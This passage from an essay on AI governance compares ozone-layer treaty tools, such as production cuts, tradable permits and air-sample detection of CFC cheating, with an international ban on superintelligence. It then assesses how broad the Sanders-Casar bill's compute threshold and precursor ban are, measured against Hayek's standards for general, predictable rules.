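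The phased cuts and tradable permits used to protect the ozone layer are also a poor fit for superintelligence. Ozone damage grew with the total tonnage of chemicals produced, so halving production reduced the damage, largely regardless of which factories made the rest. A single superintelligent system might do all the harm, and a permit can't cover half a system. Governments could cap and trade the computing power used for training, but they would have to keep lowering the cap as training became more efficient.

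Cheating on a ban is also easier to detect with CFCs than it would be with superintelligence. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Air samples can't show what AI system is being trained in a data centre, so an international ban on superintelligence would need inspectors inside data centres or close tracking of chips.

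### How narrow a ban would have to be

The Sanders-Casar bill would restrict what developers can produce without setting prices. It would ban superintelligence and, during the pause, new models above 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is low, since Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by mid-2025, the oldest being GPT-4 from 2023. If courts applied the bill's precursor ban literally, the leading developers would also have to withdraw most of what they sell.

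If courts read the precursor ban narrowly, the pause would instead protect developers that already had large models, because they could keep selling them while a newcomer could not train its first. After the pause, entry would depend on whether a company that met the department's published rules had a right to a charter. The bill meets Hayek's demand that general rules treat everyone alike, but not his demand that they be predictable, because its list of traits is too vague for a developer to know in advance what is illegal.

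A ban limited to systems that pass an agreed test for superhuman ability in most fields would leave the rest of the AI market about as free as the refrigerator market was after 1996. Such a ban would probably be worthwhile if it removed even a few percentage points of extinction risk from superintelligence, and if China and other countries joined. The bill as introduced would forbid far more. Casar's narrower proposal is more likely to fit a free market, but only if he specifies which decisions a person must make and leaves the rest of AI-assisted research legal.
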